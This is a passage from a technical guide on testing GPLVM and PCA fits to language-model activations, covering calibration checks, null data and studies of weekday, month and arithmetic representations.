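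All activations in a dataset share one fitted curve, so twenty datasets of 200 activations provide fewer than 4,000 independent checks. The analyst should therefore judge the result by how much coverage varies between datasets. Measuring coverage only at the activations also leaves out any gap in the data, so a test of the mapping should compare the fitted curve with the true one at evenly spaced angles, including those inside the gap.

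A model with good coverage can still be a poor model. In the experiments by Tretiakov and colleagues, the version without an encoder had the coverage closest to 95% on new oil-flow measurements, at 93.9%. The other three ranged from 97.1% to 99.5%. But that version also had by far the worst log density, probably because a few very large errors greatly reduce log density while hardly changing coverage.

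### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) checks intervals of many widths at once. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, introduced it for any Bayesian method that can produce samples from its posterior. For a GPLVM, it works like this:

1. Draw latent positions, kernel parameters and a noise variance from their priors, and draw a mapping from the GP.
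2. Generate activations from them.
3. Fit the model and draw L samples from its posterior.
4. Choose one number to test, such as the noise variance, and count how many of the L samples lie below its true value. This count is the rank, from 0 to L.
5. Repeat with many datasets and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the computed posterior is right, the true value behaves like one more sample from it, so its rank among the L samples is equally likely to be any of the L + 1 possible ranks. The histogram of ranks is then flat apart from chance. A U-shaped histogram means that the posterior is too narrow, because the true value lies above or below nearly all the samples too often. A hump in the middle means that the posterior is too wide. A slope means that the posterior is biased, and samples that are too low produce ranks that are too high.

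Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 datasets for each bar of the histogram. With L = 99 and 20 bars that each cover five rank values, that takes 400 fits, and about 99% of the bars should then contain between 10 and 32 of the 400 ranks. A single simulated dataset is not enough, because a correct 95% interval misses the true value one time in 20 and an interval ten times too wide almost never misses it.

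The fit must use the same priors as the simulation. A standard GPLVM optimises its kernel parameters and noise variance without priors, so the analyst has to add priors for them or fix their values, and do the same in both the simulation and the fit.

### Fixing rotation and reflection

Latent angles need a further step before SBC can test them. With a circular kernel and a uniform prior, rotating all the angles by the same amount changes neither the likelihood nor the prior. The exact posterior for any single angle is therefore uniform, even when the data determine the differences between angles precisely. A variational fit usually gives each angle a narrow distribution around its value under one arbitrary rotation. Nearly all the ranks are then 0 or L, so the histogram is U-shaped even if the fit estimates every difference correctly.

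One solution is to choose a convention that does not depend on the true angles, such as setting the first activation's angle to zero and choosing the direction so that the second activation's angle is between 0 and π. The analyst applies this convention to the true angles and to every posterior sample. Another solution is to test a quantity that rotation and reflection leave unchanged, such as the cosine of the difference between two angles. On the noisy circle, this difference has a standard deviation of about 0.14 radians, compared with 0.1 for a single angle, because both activations contribute noise.

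Aligning the fit with the true angles is acceptable in a coverage test but not in simulation-based calibration (SBC), where the same calculation has to apply to the truth and to every sample. Even in a coverage test, alignment makes the fit look more accurate than it is when there are few points. If the fitted angles of seven centroids are random guesses, the cosine of the errors averages 0 before alignment and about 0.4 after the best shift and reflection, where 1 is perfect. With 200 activations, the aligned average is only about 0.08. More flexible alignments inflate the result more. If the analyst uses linear regression to predict a true value from two latent coordinates, random coordinates for seven centroids explain a third of the true value's variance on average.

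Alignment also removes any error that all the angles share. With seven points and otherwise correct error bars, this raises the coverage of a 95% interval to about 96.6%. Estimating the alignment from half of the activations and scoring only the other half corrects this.

### What calibration tests have found and can miss

Mukherjee and colleagues used SBC to test latent positions on 50 simulated datasets per setting. The noisy measurements already fixed the latent axis, so they needed no extra convention to fix it. Their sampled sine-wave model was well calibrated throughout the main simulation, while the variational GPLVM was not, especially with more output coordinates. In a harder simulation, where the lengthscale varied widely between outputs, the sine-wave model also had trouble when it used few waves, but adding waves fixed this.

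The variational model's approximation and its priors may both have contributed to its failure, because the priors did not match the simulation and such a mismatch can also distort the ranks. The exact GP had the right priors but still failed with 20 outputs, which Mukherjee and colleagues attribute mainly to a sampler that had not converged. An exact model can therefore have worse error bars than an approximate one if its computation is less reliable.

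Passing simulation-based calibration (SBC) shows only that the computation is correct for data that follow the model's own assumptions. A GPLVM that assumes equal noise in every direction could pass and still be badly overconfident about activations whose noise runs along the curve. The analyst also needs a coverage test on synthetic data with realistic noise.

A model that has learned nothing can also pass. If the posterior equals the prior, the true value is a typical draw from it and the ranks are uniform. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) shows that SBC can detect this if the ranked quantity also depends on the data, and recommends using the likelihood. On a known noisy circle, a collapsed model might give every activation a uniform distribution over all angles. The true angle would then have a higher likelihood than about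 97% of the samples, so the likelihood ranks would cluster near the top.

SBC draws its datasets from the whole prior, and many may look nothing like the real activations. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version that stays close to the observed data. As *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) explains, the analyst fits the real data and draws parameters from the posterior. Each draw generates a new dataset, and the analyst refits the model to the real and new data together. The analyst then checks whether the ranks of the original draws among the new posterior samples are uniform. In a GPLVM, the new data could be a second activation at each drawn latent position, which would double the number of activations to fit. Säilynoja and colleagues tested the method on three other kinds of model, but not on a GPLVM.

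### Comparing PCA and a GPLVM on unseen data

The true latent positions are unknown for real activations, but an analyst can still test a model's predictions. One score is the average log density of held-out activations. Another is the hidden-coordinate test that Jensen and colleagues used to compare latent spaces, which also prevents a model from scoring well by copying its input. Some precautions are needed to make the scores of PCA and a GPLVM comparable.

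- Use PPCA rather than plain PCA, and choose the number of latent coordinates separately for each model, using only training data.
- Score both models in the same units. Dividing all 64 coordinates by 2 raises every log density by 64 × log 2, or about 44. If the GPLVM receives only the leading principal components, score PPCA on the same components.
- Use importance sampling to make the Bayesian GPLVM's approximate log density more accurate, since PPCA's is exact.
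- Put all activations from one document on the same side of the split. Otherwise a model can benefit from having seen the same context in training.
- Hide the same coordinates from both models and repeat with several random choices.

Squared error is a weak score for this comparison. With 32 coordinates of the noisy circle hidden, always predicting the average gives a total squared error of about 0.82. PPCA reduces this to 0.339, and a model given the exact circle reaches 0.330. Noise accounts for 0.32 of each figure, so a GPLVM could improve on PPCA by only about 0.009. The log density of the hidden half separates the models better, with a difference of about 0.3 per activation, compared with 1.2 for complete activations.

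### Data with no shape to find

A flexible model may score higher than PPCA, which fits a Gaussian, even when the activations contain no loop. Fitting the model to null data, which are built without a loop but otherwise resemble the real activations, shows how often the analysis reports a loop anyway.

| Null data | How to generate it | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Spread positions evenly along one direction and add noise | The curve closes or bends |
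| Unrelated clusters | Draw an independent random centroid for each label and add the scatter of real activations | The labels have a meaningful order |
| Gaussian cloud | Draw from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the real activations | There is any structure beyond the covariance |
| Smooth random walk | Add a random step from each label to the next, then average over neighbouring labels | The curve has a particular shape, not just similar neighbours |

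Null datasets should match the real one in sample size, noise and length of the activation vectors. The analyst must also repeat on the null data every choice made on the real data. If the analyst tried ten layers and kept the clearest loop, they must also keep the clearest loop from ten null layers, which should be as similar to one another as the real layers are.

### Waves and loops that PCA creates

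The random walk is the most instructive null because PCA turns it into regular curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied walks whose dimension is much larger than their number of steps n. They proved that for long walks, the score on component k at step t is proportional to

cos(πkt/n),

and that component k holds a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component therefore holds 61%, and the first two hold 76%. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves closely.

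Plotting the walk's first component against its second gives a horseshoe, and plotting the second against the third gives a curve that crosses itself and encloses a loop. The walk itself never returns to an earlier point, because its steps are nearly perpendicular in so many dimensions and the distance between two points therefore grows with the square root of the number of steps between them. A test for loops in the full activation space would not produce this false positive, provided that noise doesn't hide the distances.

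Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied how a network's weights move during training, but their mathematics applies to any ordered set of vectors. By their formula, the first six principal components of a random walk account for 91% of its variance. The first six components of Haiku's character-count averages account for 95%, so the 95% figure alone is weak evidence of special structure.

PCA produces oscillating components from random walks, and Shinn (2023) found that it also produces them from smooth signals and from brief signals shifted in time. Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss this finding in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* and warn that very different datasets can have similar principal components.

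*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through a simple case with shifted signals. Every neuron has the same bell-shaped response z(t), but neuron i responds slightly earlier or later, by τᵢ. For a small shift,

z(t + τᵢ) ≈ z(t) + τᵢ z′(t),

where z′ is the derivative. Without the shifts, the responses would lie on one line. With them, PCA finds a second component that resembles z′. If we plot z against z′, the path leaves zero as the response rises and returns by another route as it falls, which makes a loop.

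In the brain data, these shifts can arise from combining neurons recorded in different sessions. All coordinates of a language model's activation come from the same computation, so this cause is absent. A loop of this kind would reflect a real difference between coordinates but would not mean the underlying quantity is circular.

### Seven weekdays and twelve months

Seven points in a plane always have some order around their centre, whether or not they form a ring. If the starting point and direction don't matter, seven labels have 6!/2 = 360 possible orders. If the centroids are unrelated, each order is equally likely in any view chosen without looking at the labels, so the chance of calendar order in one view is 1/360, or about 0.3%.

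Analysts rarely look at only one view. Seven centroids span at most six dimensions, so PCA gives three separate planes per layer, and a model with 32 layers gives 96 views. If the views were independent, the chance of seeing calendar order at least once would be

1 − (359/360)⁹⁶ ≈ 23%.

If the analyst also accepted orders with one pair of neighbouring days swapped, 8 of the 360 orders would count, and the chance would rise to 88%. Real layers are not independent, because each one adds to the same residual stream. The effective number of views is therefore smaller than 96, but it is hard to say by how much.

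Twelve months have 11!/2 = 19,958,400 possible circular orders. The chance of finding calendar order in 96 independent views is about 1 in 200,000, and allowing one adjacent swap raises it only to about 1 in 16,000, so finding calendar order is strong evidence against unrelated centroids, even after a wide search.

For weekdays, the analyst has to limit the number of views before looking at any of them. With about 18 views, the chance of a false discovery is 5%. Repeating the analysis with new prompts doesn't add independent evidence about the order, because the same network tends to give the same centroids, whatever their arrangement. A separately trained network provides a better test.

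Using the labels to choose the plane invalidates the calculation. If seven centroids are all equally far apart, each of their 360 possible circular orders forms a perfect ring in some plane that captures a third of the variance. The relevant test is then whether the calendar order explains more variance than the other 359, as in Jerpelea's test of his planted ring.

Ruling out unrelated centroids does not establish a continuous circular variable, because similarity between the activations of neighbouring days could also explain the ring. Neighbouring points are similar in a random walk that returns to its start after seven steps. In a high-dimensional space, the walk's first two principal components place the days in calendar order around a ring and explain about 66% of the variance. Neither the order nor the roundness of the ring shows that the network represents positions between the days,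 which is the point in dispute for weekdays.

### A decision rule for reporting a loop

The following rule combines these tests. Its thresholds are conventions, and an analyst should choose the thresholds, layers and labels before fitting any model.

1. **Restarts.** Fit each latent space from at least ten starting positions. The best three circular fits should agree on the order of the activations, apart from differences within their stated uncertainty.
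2. **Rival topologies.** Compare the circle with a line, a plane and a set of separate clusters, using the log density of hidden coordinates. Give the line a uniform prior on an interval, so that the prior doesn't favour the circle. The circle should beat every rival by more than two standard errors, calculated across documents.
3. **Null data.** Run the same comparison on 19 datasets of each null type. The circle's margin over its best rival should be larger on the real data than on all 19. For any one null type, this happens by chance at most one time in 20.
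4. **Coverage.** Generate circles with the variance spectrum and noise of the real activations. The 95% intervals for latent positions should contain between 90% and 98% of the true values, both overall and in the sparsest quarter of the circle.

Fitting the null data takes the most computation. Four null types, 19 datasets, ten starts and four latent spaces or cluster models require 3,040 fits. At 100 seconds per fit, that is about 84 hours on one graphics card. Testing only the nulls that bear on the claim reduces this time, as does starting with a quick check of the PCA plots.

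If the restarts disagree, the analyst has no stable shape to report. If the circle fails the comparison with a rival or a null, the analyst cannot report a loop, but can still report a smooth ordering or a set of clusters where the data support one. If only the coverage test fails, the analyst can still report the loop, but its error bars are unreliable. The analyst can then widen the intervals until they reach 95% coverage on the synthetic circles, and state that the correction depends on how closely the noise in those circles matches the real noise.

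## Fitting the model to language-model activations

*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) studies how three language models represent arithmetic. It cites the GPLVM but does not fit one, because it takes each activation's position from a label and so has no latent positions to infer. It is still relevant because it compares candidate shapes on real activations by marginal likelihood and tests whether a shape belongs to the quantity under study.

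### Arithmetic with known positions

The three models are GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. Every prompt gave the same instruction to output only a number, then a problem such as 23*17=, with both operands between 0 and 99. The researchers read the residual stream at the final equals sign, at five layers per model. They kept only the problems that the model answered correctly, which left between 7,718 and 9,963 of the 10,000 addition problems. They examined 108 concepts, such as digits, carries and partial products, and preprocessed the activations in three ways. Each combination of model, layer, concept and preprocessing method is a separate case, which makes 4,860 cases.

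For each case, Kumar and colleagues average the activations for each value of the concept and keep the directions in which these centroids vary more than chance. The median number of directions is nine. Within them, the model for activation n is

zₙ = Wᵀφ(vₙ) + εₙ,

where vₙ is the known value of the concept, φ lists the features of a candidate shape, and the weights W have a Gaussian prior with variance α. For a circle with period T, the features are 1, cos(2πv/T) and sin(2πv/T). Integrating over W gives each coordinate a GP with the kernel

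α[1 + cos(2π(v − v′)/T)].

This is GP regression at known inputs, with a kernel that allows only ellipses. The paper calls the model the linear-Gaussian limit of the GPLVM.

The other candidates include a line, a helix, a "ribbon" (a helix whose radius changes with the value) and a "torus" (two circles with different periods). A cubic polynomial is the baseline. Of 1,457 cases with a fit, the ribbon had the highest marginal likelihood in 1,208, the torus in 230 and the plain circle in only four.

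The ribbon's success is hard to interpret because the ribbon is the most flexible candidate and includes the circle and the helix as special cases. The penalty for an extra feature is typically a few nats per coordinate, while the median lead over the baseline was 10,866 nats for the main concepts in the best-supported comparisons. With thousands of problems per case, almost any consistent departure from a perfect circle outweighs the penalty. A GP with a circular kernel would have been a stronger baseline, since it can fit any smooth closed shape.

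The torus may not need a second latent angle. Its kernel's periods of 10 and 5 correspond to the first and second harmonics of a single circle, so the ten digits lie on one closed curve that bends out of a plane. A GPLVM with one circular coordinate and a moderately short lengthscale could describe this curve.

To test whether a shape belongs to its concept, the researchers listed related concepts beforehand, removed their directions from the activations, and refitted the shapes. They call a shape "owned" if its lead over the baseline grew and "inherited" if it did not. Only 253 of 1,330 shapes (19%) were owned. The rule is strict, because a shape that kept 95% of its lead would count as inherited. Arithmetic can also determine the result in advance. For example, the last digit of 23 × 17 depends only on 3 × 7, so each centroid for the last digit is an average of centroids for that partial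 product, and removing the partial product's directions also removes the digit's.

The 81% figure for inherited shapes probably overstates how much of the geometry is inherited, but the problem also affects GPLVMs. A GPLVM fitted to activations grouped by one quantity can trace a curve that reflects another quantity. Analysts should compare the fitted positions with every related label they have.

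Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the models use the shapes. Replacing an activation's coordinates along a shape's directions with their mean lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 percentage points. Doing the same for all the directions that separate the centroids lowered it by 12.6 points. Owned shapes affected the output about as often as inherited ones (41% and 42% of cases).

The study uses permutation tests as controls, but it doesn't test the method on artificial activations of known shape or compare it with PCA. Its noise model allows a different spread for each value but assumes equal noise in every retained direction. All results come from one prompt, one token position and correctly answered problems, so they don't show how the same quantities look in ordinary text.

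### A GPLVM for images and captions

In *Probabilistic Embeddings for Frozen Vision-Language Models*, Venkataramanan, Bodesheim and Denzler (2025) fit a GPLVM to vectors from trained networks. Their method, GroVE, works with CLIP and BLIP, two models that convert images and captions into vectors in a shared space, and leaves those models unchanged. A matching image and caption share one latent position with 5 or 10 coordinates. One GP maps that position to the image vector and another maps it to the caption vector. Each GP uses 250 inducing points.

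Training combines the usual variational bound for reconstructing the vectors with a KL divergence that pushes the two GPs' predictions for a matching pair together. The best settings gave the KL term 40,000 times the weight of the bound, although the two are on different scales. For a new image or caption, the method searches for a latent position from a random start, then reports the predicted variance, averaged over all coordinates, as the uncertainty.

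The main test measures whether high uncertainty predicts failure in searches such as finding the caption that belongs to an image. The score is the negative of the rank correlation between the uncertainty level and the share of searches whose first result was correct, multiplied by the R² of a straight-line fit between the two. A perfect score is 1. The table compares GroVE on CLIP with a simple alternative that uses the cosine distance between the image and caption vectors as the uncertainty.

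| Search and method | Flickr30k | MS-COCO | Birds | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image to caption, GroVE | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Image to caption, cosine distance | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Caption to image, GroVE | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Caption to image, cosine distance | 0.73 | 0.61 | −0.06 | 0.05 |

GroVE did best in most comparisons with six other methods, especially on the specialised bird and flower images. But for finding MS-COCO images with BLIP, it scored 0.22, while cosine distance scored 0.80. In a separate test on answering questions about images, GroVE reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 0.24, compared with 0.48 for the next best method.

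These scores do not measure the coverage of latent positions. Multiplying every predicted variance by 100 would make a 95% interval ten times as wide but leave both parts of the search score unchanged. Venkataramanan and colleagues had no true latent positions to compare with, and they did not aim to estimate positions accurately.

GroVE's single uncertainty number is meant to capture the ambiguity of an input, but it can mix ambiguity with uncertainty about the mapping. The caption "a dog on a beach" is ambiguous because it fits thousands of photographs, and this remains true however precisely the manifold of caption vectors is known. An unusual but clear caption may have high mapping uncertainty because it lies where training examples are sparse. The alignment objective also changes the variances to make image and caption predictions agree, so they are no longer just the posterior uncertainty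 of a GPLVM.

### Probes that need labels

*Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) uses a GP to map known activations to the probability of a label, such as "rabbit". This is the opposite direction from a GPLVM, which maps unknown latent positions to activations. The probe needs labelled examples and does not infer latent positions.

The probe separates epistemic uncertainty from aleatory uncertainty. Here, epistemic uncertainty comes from having too few labelled examples near the activation, and aleatory uncertainty comes from conflicting labels on similar activations. The probe gave olives a 57% chance of being a fruit, with low epistemic uncertainty, because people disagree about whether olives are fruit. With one labelled rabbit, the probe gave a new rabbit image a probability of 0.96. Adding a dog as a negative example lowered this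 to 0.6, because the image model places rabbits and dogs close together.

For weekdays, such a probe could estimate the probability that an activation belongs to the class "Monday" and how much that estimate depends on scarce examples, but it could not determine where the activation lies between Monday and Tuesday, or whether any activations lie between them.

### The weekday circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circular representations of the weekdays without searching for weekdays specifically. They trained or downloaded sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, grouped similar autoencoder directions, and examined the part of the activations that each group reconstructed. In each model, the seven days formed a circle in calendar order in one group's reconstruction. The circle usually appeared in the second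 and third principal components because the first measured overall strength, which set the circle's radius, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

The researchers then tested whether models use the circle to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 such prompts correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 answered only 8 correctly, although it also has the circle.

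For the intervention, Engels and colleagues took the five leading principal components of the activations at the weekday token and fitted a linear map from them to seven evenly spaced points on a circle. To replace Monday with Friday, they moved the activation to Friday's point and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about Friday.

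The fitted map alone is weak evidence for a circle. Seven centroids differ in at most six dimensions, and the map can use five. If those five components contained only differences between days, the map would explain about five sixths of the variance of the target points even for unrelated centroids. The change in the model's answers is much better evidence because it shows the model uses the information in this plane. But the intervention used only the seven points for actual days.

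Another experiment set the activation to points inside, outside and between the points for the seven days. The most likely answer depended mainly on the angle. But the answer was always one of seven days, so the plot would show seven wedges whether the model used a continuous angle or chose the nearest of seven states.

The same paper reports that nothing lies between neighbouring days in the original circles. It then tests phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" in Mistral 7B. At layer 30, the early phrase moved towards Sunday and the late phrase towards Tuesday. This was the most direct evidence that the angle could represent continuous time.

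### Circles from word co-occurrence

Statistics of text may explain why such circles form. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start with simple word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word according to which words appear near each other. Earlier work had shown that these vectors come from the leading eigenvectors of a matrix of normalised co-occurrence rates. For two words i and j, the entry is approximately

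log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ),

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the words occur near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their individual probabilities.

The main cyclic example is the months. If the co-occurrence rate of two months depends only on the number of months between them, each row of the matrix is the row above shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of every such matrix are sines and cosines, so the twelve month vectors must lie on a harmonic circle, whose amplitudes depend on how quickly co-occurrence falls with distance. The researchers compared the predicted shapes with embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with the internal representations of a large language model, and reported excellent agreement.

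Fitting a GPLVM means matching a kernel matrix to the inner products between activations. Karkada and colleagues predict that the inner product between the activations for two months depends only on the interval between those months, which is what a circular kernel assumes.

The predicted curve is rougher than the usual kernels expect, though. In the data, co-occurrence fell roughly exponentially with distance. With a year scaled to length 2 and a decay length of σ, the squared amplitude of harmonic n is then proportional to

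1/(1 + σ²π²n²).

With an exponential kernel, the distance between two nearby points grows with the square root of the interval, whereas with a smooth kernel, such as the squared-exponential or the usual circular one, it grows in proportion to the interval. When the exponential kernel's σ is long compared with a year, the squared distance between months k apart is proportional to k(12 − k). Neighbouring months are then 55% as far apart as opposite months, compared with 26% on a flat circle. A smooth kernel would need a short lengthscale to fit this pattern, or would have to treat part of it as noise, so an analyst fitting centroids should also try an exponential kernel.

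In the same limit, the distances are exactly those of a random walk that returns to its start, which PCA shows as a ring in the right order. If weekdays follow this pattern too, the theory can explain their circle using only the seven words and the co-occurrence rates between them, without any activation that represents a time between two days.

A continuous quantity may nevertheless shape the text. When the researchers removed every sentence in which two months occur together, the months still formed a circle in embeddings of moderate dimension. They attribute this to the many other words whose frequency depends on the time of year. This supports a continuous cause in the data, but the network could still represent each month as a separate state.

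### Movement along spokes

Gupta and colleagues looked for activations that lie between those for the weekdays, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They first repeated the time-of-day test with 22 different hours, in prompts such as "It was 7pm on Monday". The largest principal component mostly tracked the hour, and the next two contained the weekday circle. About 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle.

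Times shifted the activations slightly around the circle, in the direction that Engels and colleagues had found. But the largest shift for a clock time was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Changes of the same size outside the circle, along the difference between "late" and "early", moved the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore does not seem to use the angle to determine the time of day.

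Sentences that were uncertain between two days did not produce activations in the gaps either. The researchers wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied the adverbs. As the two days became equally likely, activations moved inwards along one day's spoke, and their average distance from the centre fell by 21% to 27%. When the sentence favoured the other day, most activations lay on that day's spoke. For days two or three apart, the activations formed two clusters rather than a continuous path.

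A GPLVM with only a circular latent coordinate would treat most of this inward movement as noise. If the radius falls from 0.56 to 0.43, as it did for days two apart, the standard deviation of the fitted angle increases by only about 14%. Either a circle combined with a linear coordinate or a two-dimensional latent plane could represent the movement.

The paper also tested how strongly small changes at layer 2 affect layer 28. For changes along the circle, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive between days as at the days themselves, Mistral 6.7 times and GPT-2 XL 1.3 times. Earlier work had associated low sensitivity with naturally occurring activations, but Gupta and colleagues caution that this link is not fully understood. The contrast was also much weaker when they averaged over all directions of change (1.12 times in Llama). The tests of time and uncertainty are more direct evidence against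 a continuous weekday coordinate, but they cover only two candidates for what points between the days might represent. Weekdays are also unusually likely to be represented as separate states, because they have seven named values.

### Why seven centroids cannot establish a curve

Any number of curves pass through seven points. Suppose the days lie at angles θ = 2πk/7 on a perfect circle, for k = 0 to 6. The two curves

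(cos θ, sin θ) and (cos 8θ, sin 8θ)

agree at all seven days, because 8θ differs from θ there by a whole number of turns. Halfway between Monday and Tuesday, they are on opposite sides of the circle. The centroids fit both equally well, and only the prior preference for smooth mappings rules out the second.

A GPLVM uses only the inner products between the centroids of the seven days, which after centring contain the same information as the 21 distances between pairs of days. If the days are evenly arranged, those distances take only three values, for days one, two and three apart. A circular GPLVM has three adjustable parameters (signal variance, lengthscale and noise variance) and can match most such patterns closely, so a close fit hardly tests the model.

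Leaving out one day and predicting its centroid from the other six is a better test. A good prediction would show that the days follow a regular pattern, since unrelated centroids would fail the test. But the left-out day is one of the seven named states, so even a perfect prediction gives no information about the space between the days. Finding the centroids in calendar order has a similar limit, regardless of how often that order arises by chance.

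Evidence for a continuous curve requires inputs with intermediate values. Their activations should lie between the known points in the right order, and moving an activation along the curve should change the model's behaviour accordingly. Character counts are a better candidate for a continuous curve than weekdays because there are 150 of them, and a single activation in Claude 3.5 Haiku determines the count only to within about 5 characters. Neighbouring counts therefore overlap, whereas weekdays form separate clusters once context is removed.

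### Choosing the token and layer

What an activation contains depends on its token position. In prompts that ask for the day two days after Monday, the activation at the weekday token contains the input day, and the activation at the answer position eventually contains the answer. Gupta and colleagues could identify the day perfectly at the weekday token from layer 2 onward, but accuracy at the answer position did not exceed 80% until layer 18.

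Labelling activations at the answer position with the input day could hide a real circle. If the prompts cover all seven durations, each input day leads to each answer once, so averaging the activations for each input day cancels out the answer circle. In ordinary text, the weekday circle was clearest at the weekday itself and shrank to about a tenth of its radius at later tokens. The last token of a prompt is therefore a poor default place to read activations unless the research question is about the answer.

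Early and middle layers are better places to look for a quantity the model is using, while late layers increasingly reflect the next token it will output. In the arithmetic study, removing the directions that separate a concept's values did the most damage at the middle layer in five of the six model-task pairs. An analyst can choose the layer using a separate set of prompts. If several layers remain candidates, the false-discovery tests have to include the search over layers.

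The length of the activations also grows from layer to layer, by a factor of 3 to 9 over the layers Kumar and colleagues sampled, so analysts should rescale activations before pooling layers. Kumar and colleagues repeated their analysis after scaling every activation to length 1, and again after removing the direction that raises the score of the answer token. The share of owned shapes stayed between 18% and 20%. Refitting a GPLVM after the same two changes is an easy way to check the fit.

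### Removing context and deciding what to average

Context can make seven separate weekday states look like a continuous ring. Before correction, activations for the same weekday scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius. If the scatter is equal in both directions within the plane, its standard deviation is about 26 degrees, or half the spacing between days. The combined density of seven evenly spaced clusters with this scatter varies by only about 1% around the circle, so a GPLVM would place activations at every angle.

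Gupta and colleagues wrote seven versions of each text excerpt, differing only in the final weekday, and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. This removed the shift that the seven versions shared and reduced the scatter to 0.23 of the radius. At that level, activations are more than 20 times as dense at the days' positions as halfway between them.

The correction makes the seven activations from one excerpt sum to zero, so they are not independent observations. Some versions of an excerpt are also unnatural, for example when the text has already mentioned a date that determines the day. Subtraction does not remove context effects that enlarge or rotate the circle.

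For quantities such as character counts, an analyst often cannot change the value without changing anything else. The analyst can instead estimate the effects of context by finding the directions in which activations with the same label vary most, and then remove those directions. This can also remove part of the curve, which was one of the problems with the ownership test. The analyst should therefore fit the model with and without the correction, and run the same correction on synthetic data with a known curve.

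Centroids help estimate the average shape. Kumar and colleagues required at least 30 problems per value, and averaging 30 independent activations would reduce a scatter of 0.23 to about 0.04. But a centroid can lie where no activation does. For example, the average for sentences that are undecided between Monday and Wednesday falls between two clusters and looks like an intermediate state. A centroid's position uncertainty also describes the average, not a single activation. An analyst can look at the curve first with centroids, then fit the GPLVM to single activations to estimate noise and position uncertainty and to check for gaps.

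### What PCA preprocessing discards

Projecting the activations onto their leading principal components saves computation and removes noise, but it can discard the structure being studied. In the time-of-day prompts, the first component held 19.5% of the variance and tracked the hour, while the second and third held 13.5% and 11.5% and contained the weekday circle. Keeping only the first two components would have reduced the circle to a line. Subtracting the average of matched versions before PCA would help by removing the shared effect of the hour.

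An analyst can also run PCA on the centroids, which keeps the directions that separate the labels even if those directions have little total variance. Seven centroids need at most six components, so all of them can be kept. With many labels, the analyst can keep the components that exceed what randomly shuffled labels produce, as in the arithmetic study. Because this step uses the labels, it has to be applied to null datasets too.

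Either choice can remove small bends in the curve, such as its higher harmonics. Either also prevents the model from detecting activations that leave the retained subspace, because the data no longer include their distance from it. The arithmetic study found structure well above the noise level outside the directions it kept for each concept. Fitting the GPLVM with several numbers of components, such as 6, 20 and 50, shows whether the shape and its uncertainty depend on that number.

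### Splitting the data and comparing latent spaces

Activations from the same prompt template share wording, so a random split would place near-copies in both the training and test data. All versions of a template should stay on the same side of the split, as should all activations from one document in natural text. With 20 templates and seven days, for example, an analyst could make five groups of four templates and test on one group at a time. The PCA directions, context directions and model parameters should come only from the training groups.

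Directions fitted to one narrow set of prompts may not work elsewhere. Engels and colleagues fitted a circle to the weekday prompts at layer 8 of Mistral and compared it with the circle from the sparse autoencoder, which was trained on general text. The prompt-based circle changed the answer slightly more at layer 8 but had almost no effect at layer 6, where the autoencoder's circle still worked well. This comparison varies the layer rather than the template, but it shows that a fit to a few prompts can be fragile.

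An analysis of weekdays should compare the circle with the line, the plane and the separate clusters from the decision rule for loops, and with a circle that has an added linear coordinate for strength. Each model should predict hidden coordinates for unseen templates without receiving the labels. Leaving out the clusters would bias the comparison toward the circle, which could then fit best just by placing the seven days in a sensible order.

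Whether this comparison can work depends largely on context correction. With the uncorrected scatter, a uniform distribution around the circle and seven clusters have almost the same density, so even a large sample would barely separate them. With the corrected scatter, the clusters fit better by about 0.3 nats per activation, or about 300 nats for 1,000 activations. This estimate assumes equal scatter around every day and uses only the angle. Fewer hidden coordinates or unusual templates would reduce the advantage, so the standard error should be computed from differences between templates, not between single activations.

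## Other ways to model the same manifolds

A GPLVM estimates the latent positions, the mapping and the noise together, and it needs no labels. Several other methods lack some of these features but are simpler to fit or can handle much larger datasets. Researchers have also used some of the resulting curves and densities to change a network's output.

### A noise model around a fixed curve

Hsieh and Shanechi (2025), in *Probabilistic Geometric Principal Component Analysis with Application to Neural Data*, split the problem in two. They first fit a curve to the data, then hold it fixed while they estimate the noise around it. Their model, PGPCA, is

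y = f(z) + A(z)Wx + ε.

f(z) is the point at position z on the curve, and the columns of A(z) are perpendicular axes at that point. W contains the directions in which the data scatter most around the curve, x is a standard Gaussian vector, and ε is noise with equal variance in every direction. If f(z) and A(z) are constant, the model becomes PPCA.

To get a loop, Hsieh and Shanechi group the data into ten clusters, find the shortest closed tour through the cluster centres, and draw a smooth curve through them in that order. An algorithm then alternates between two steps:

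1. For each data point, compute the probability that it belongs to each of several hundred landmarks along the curve.
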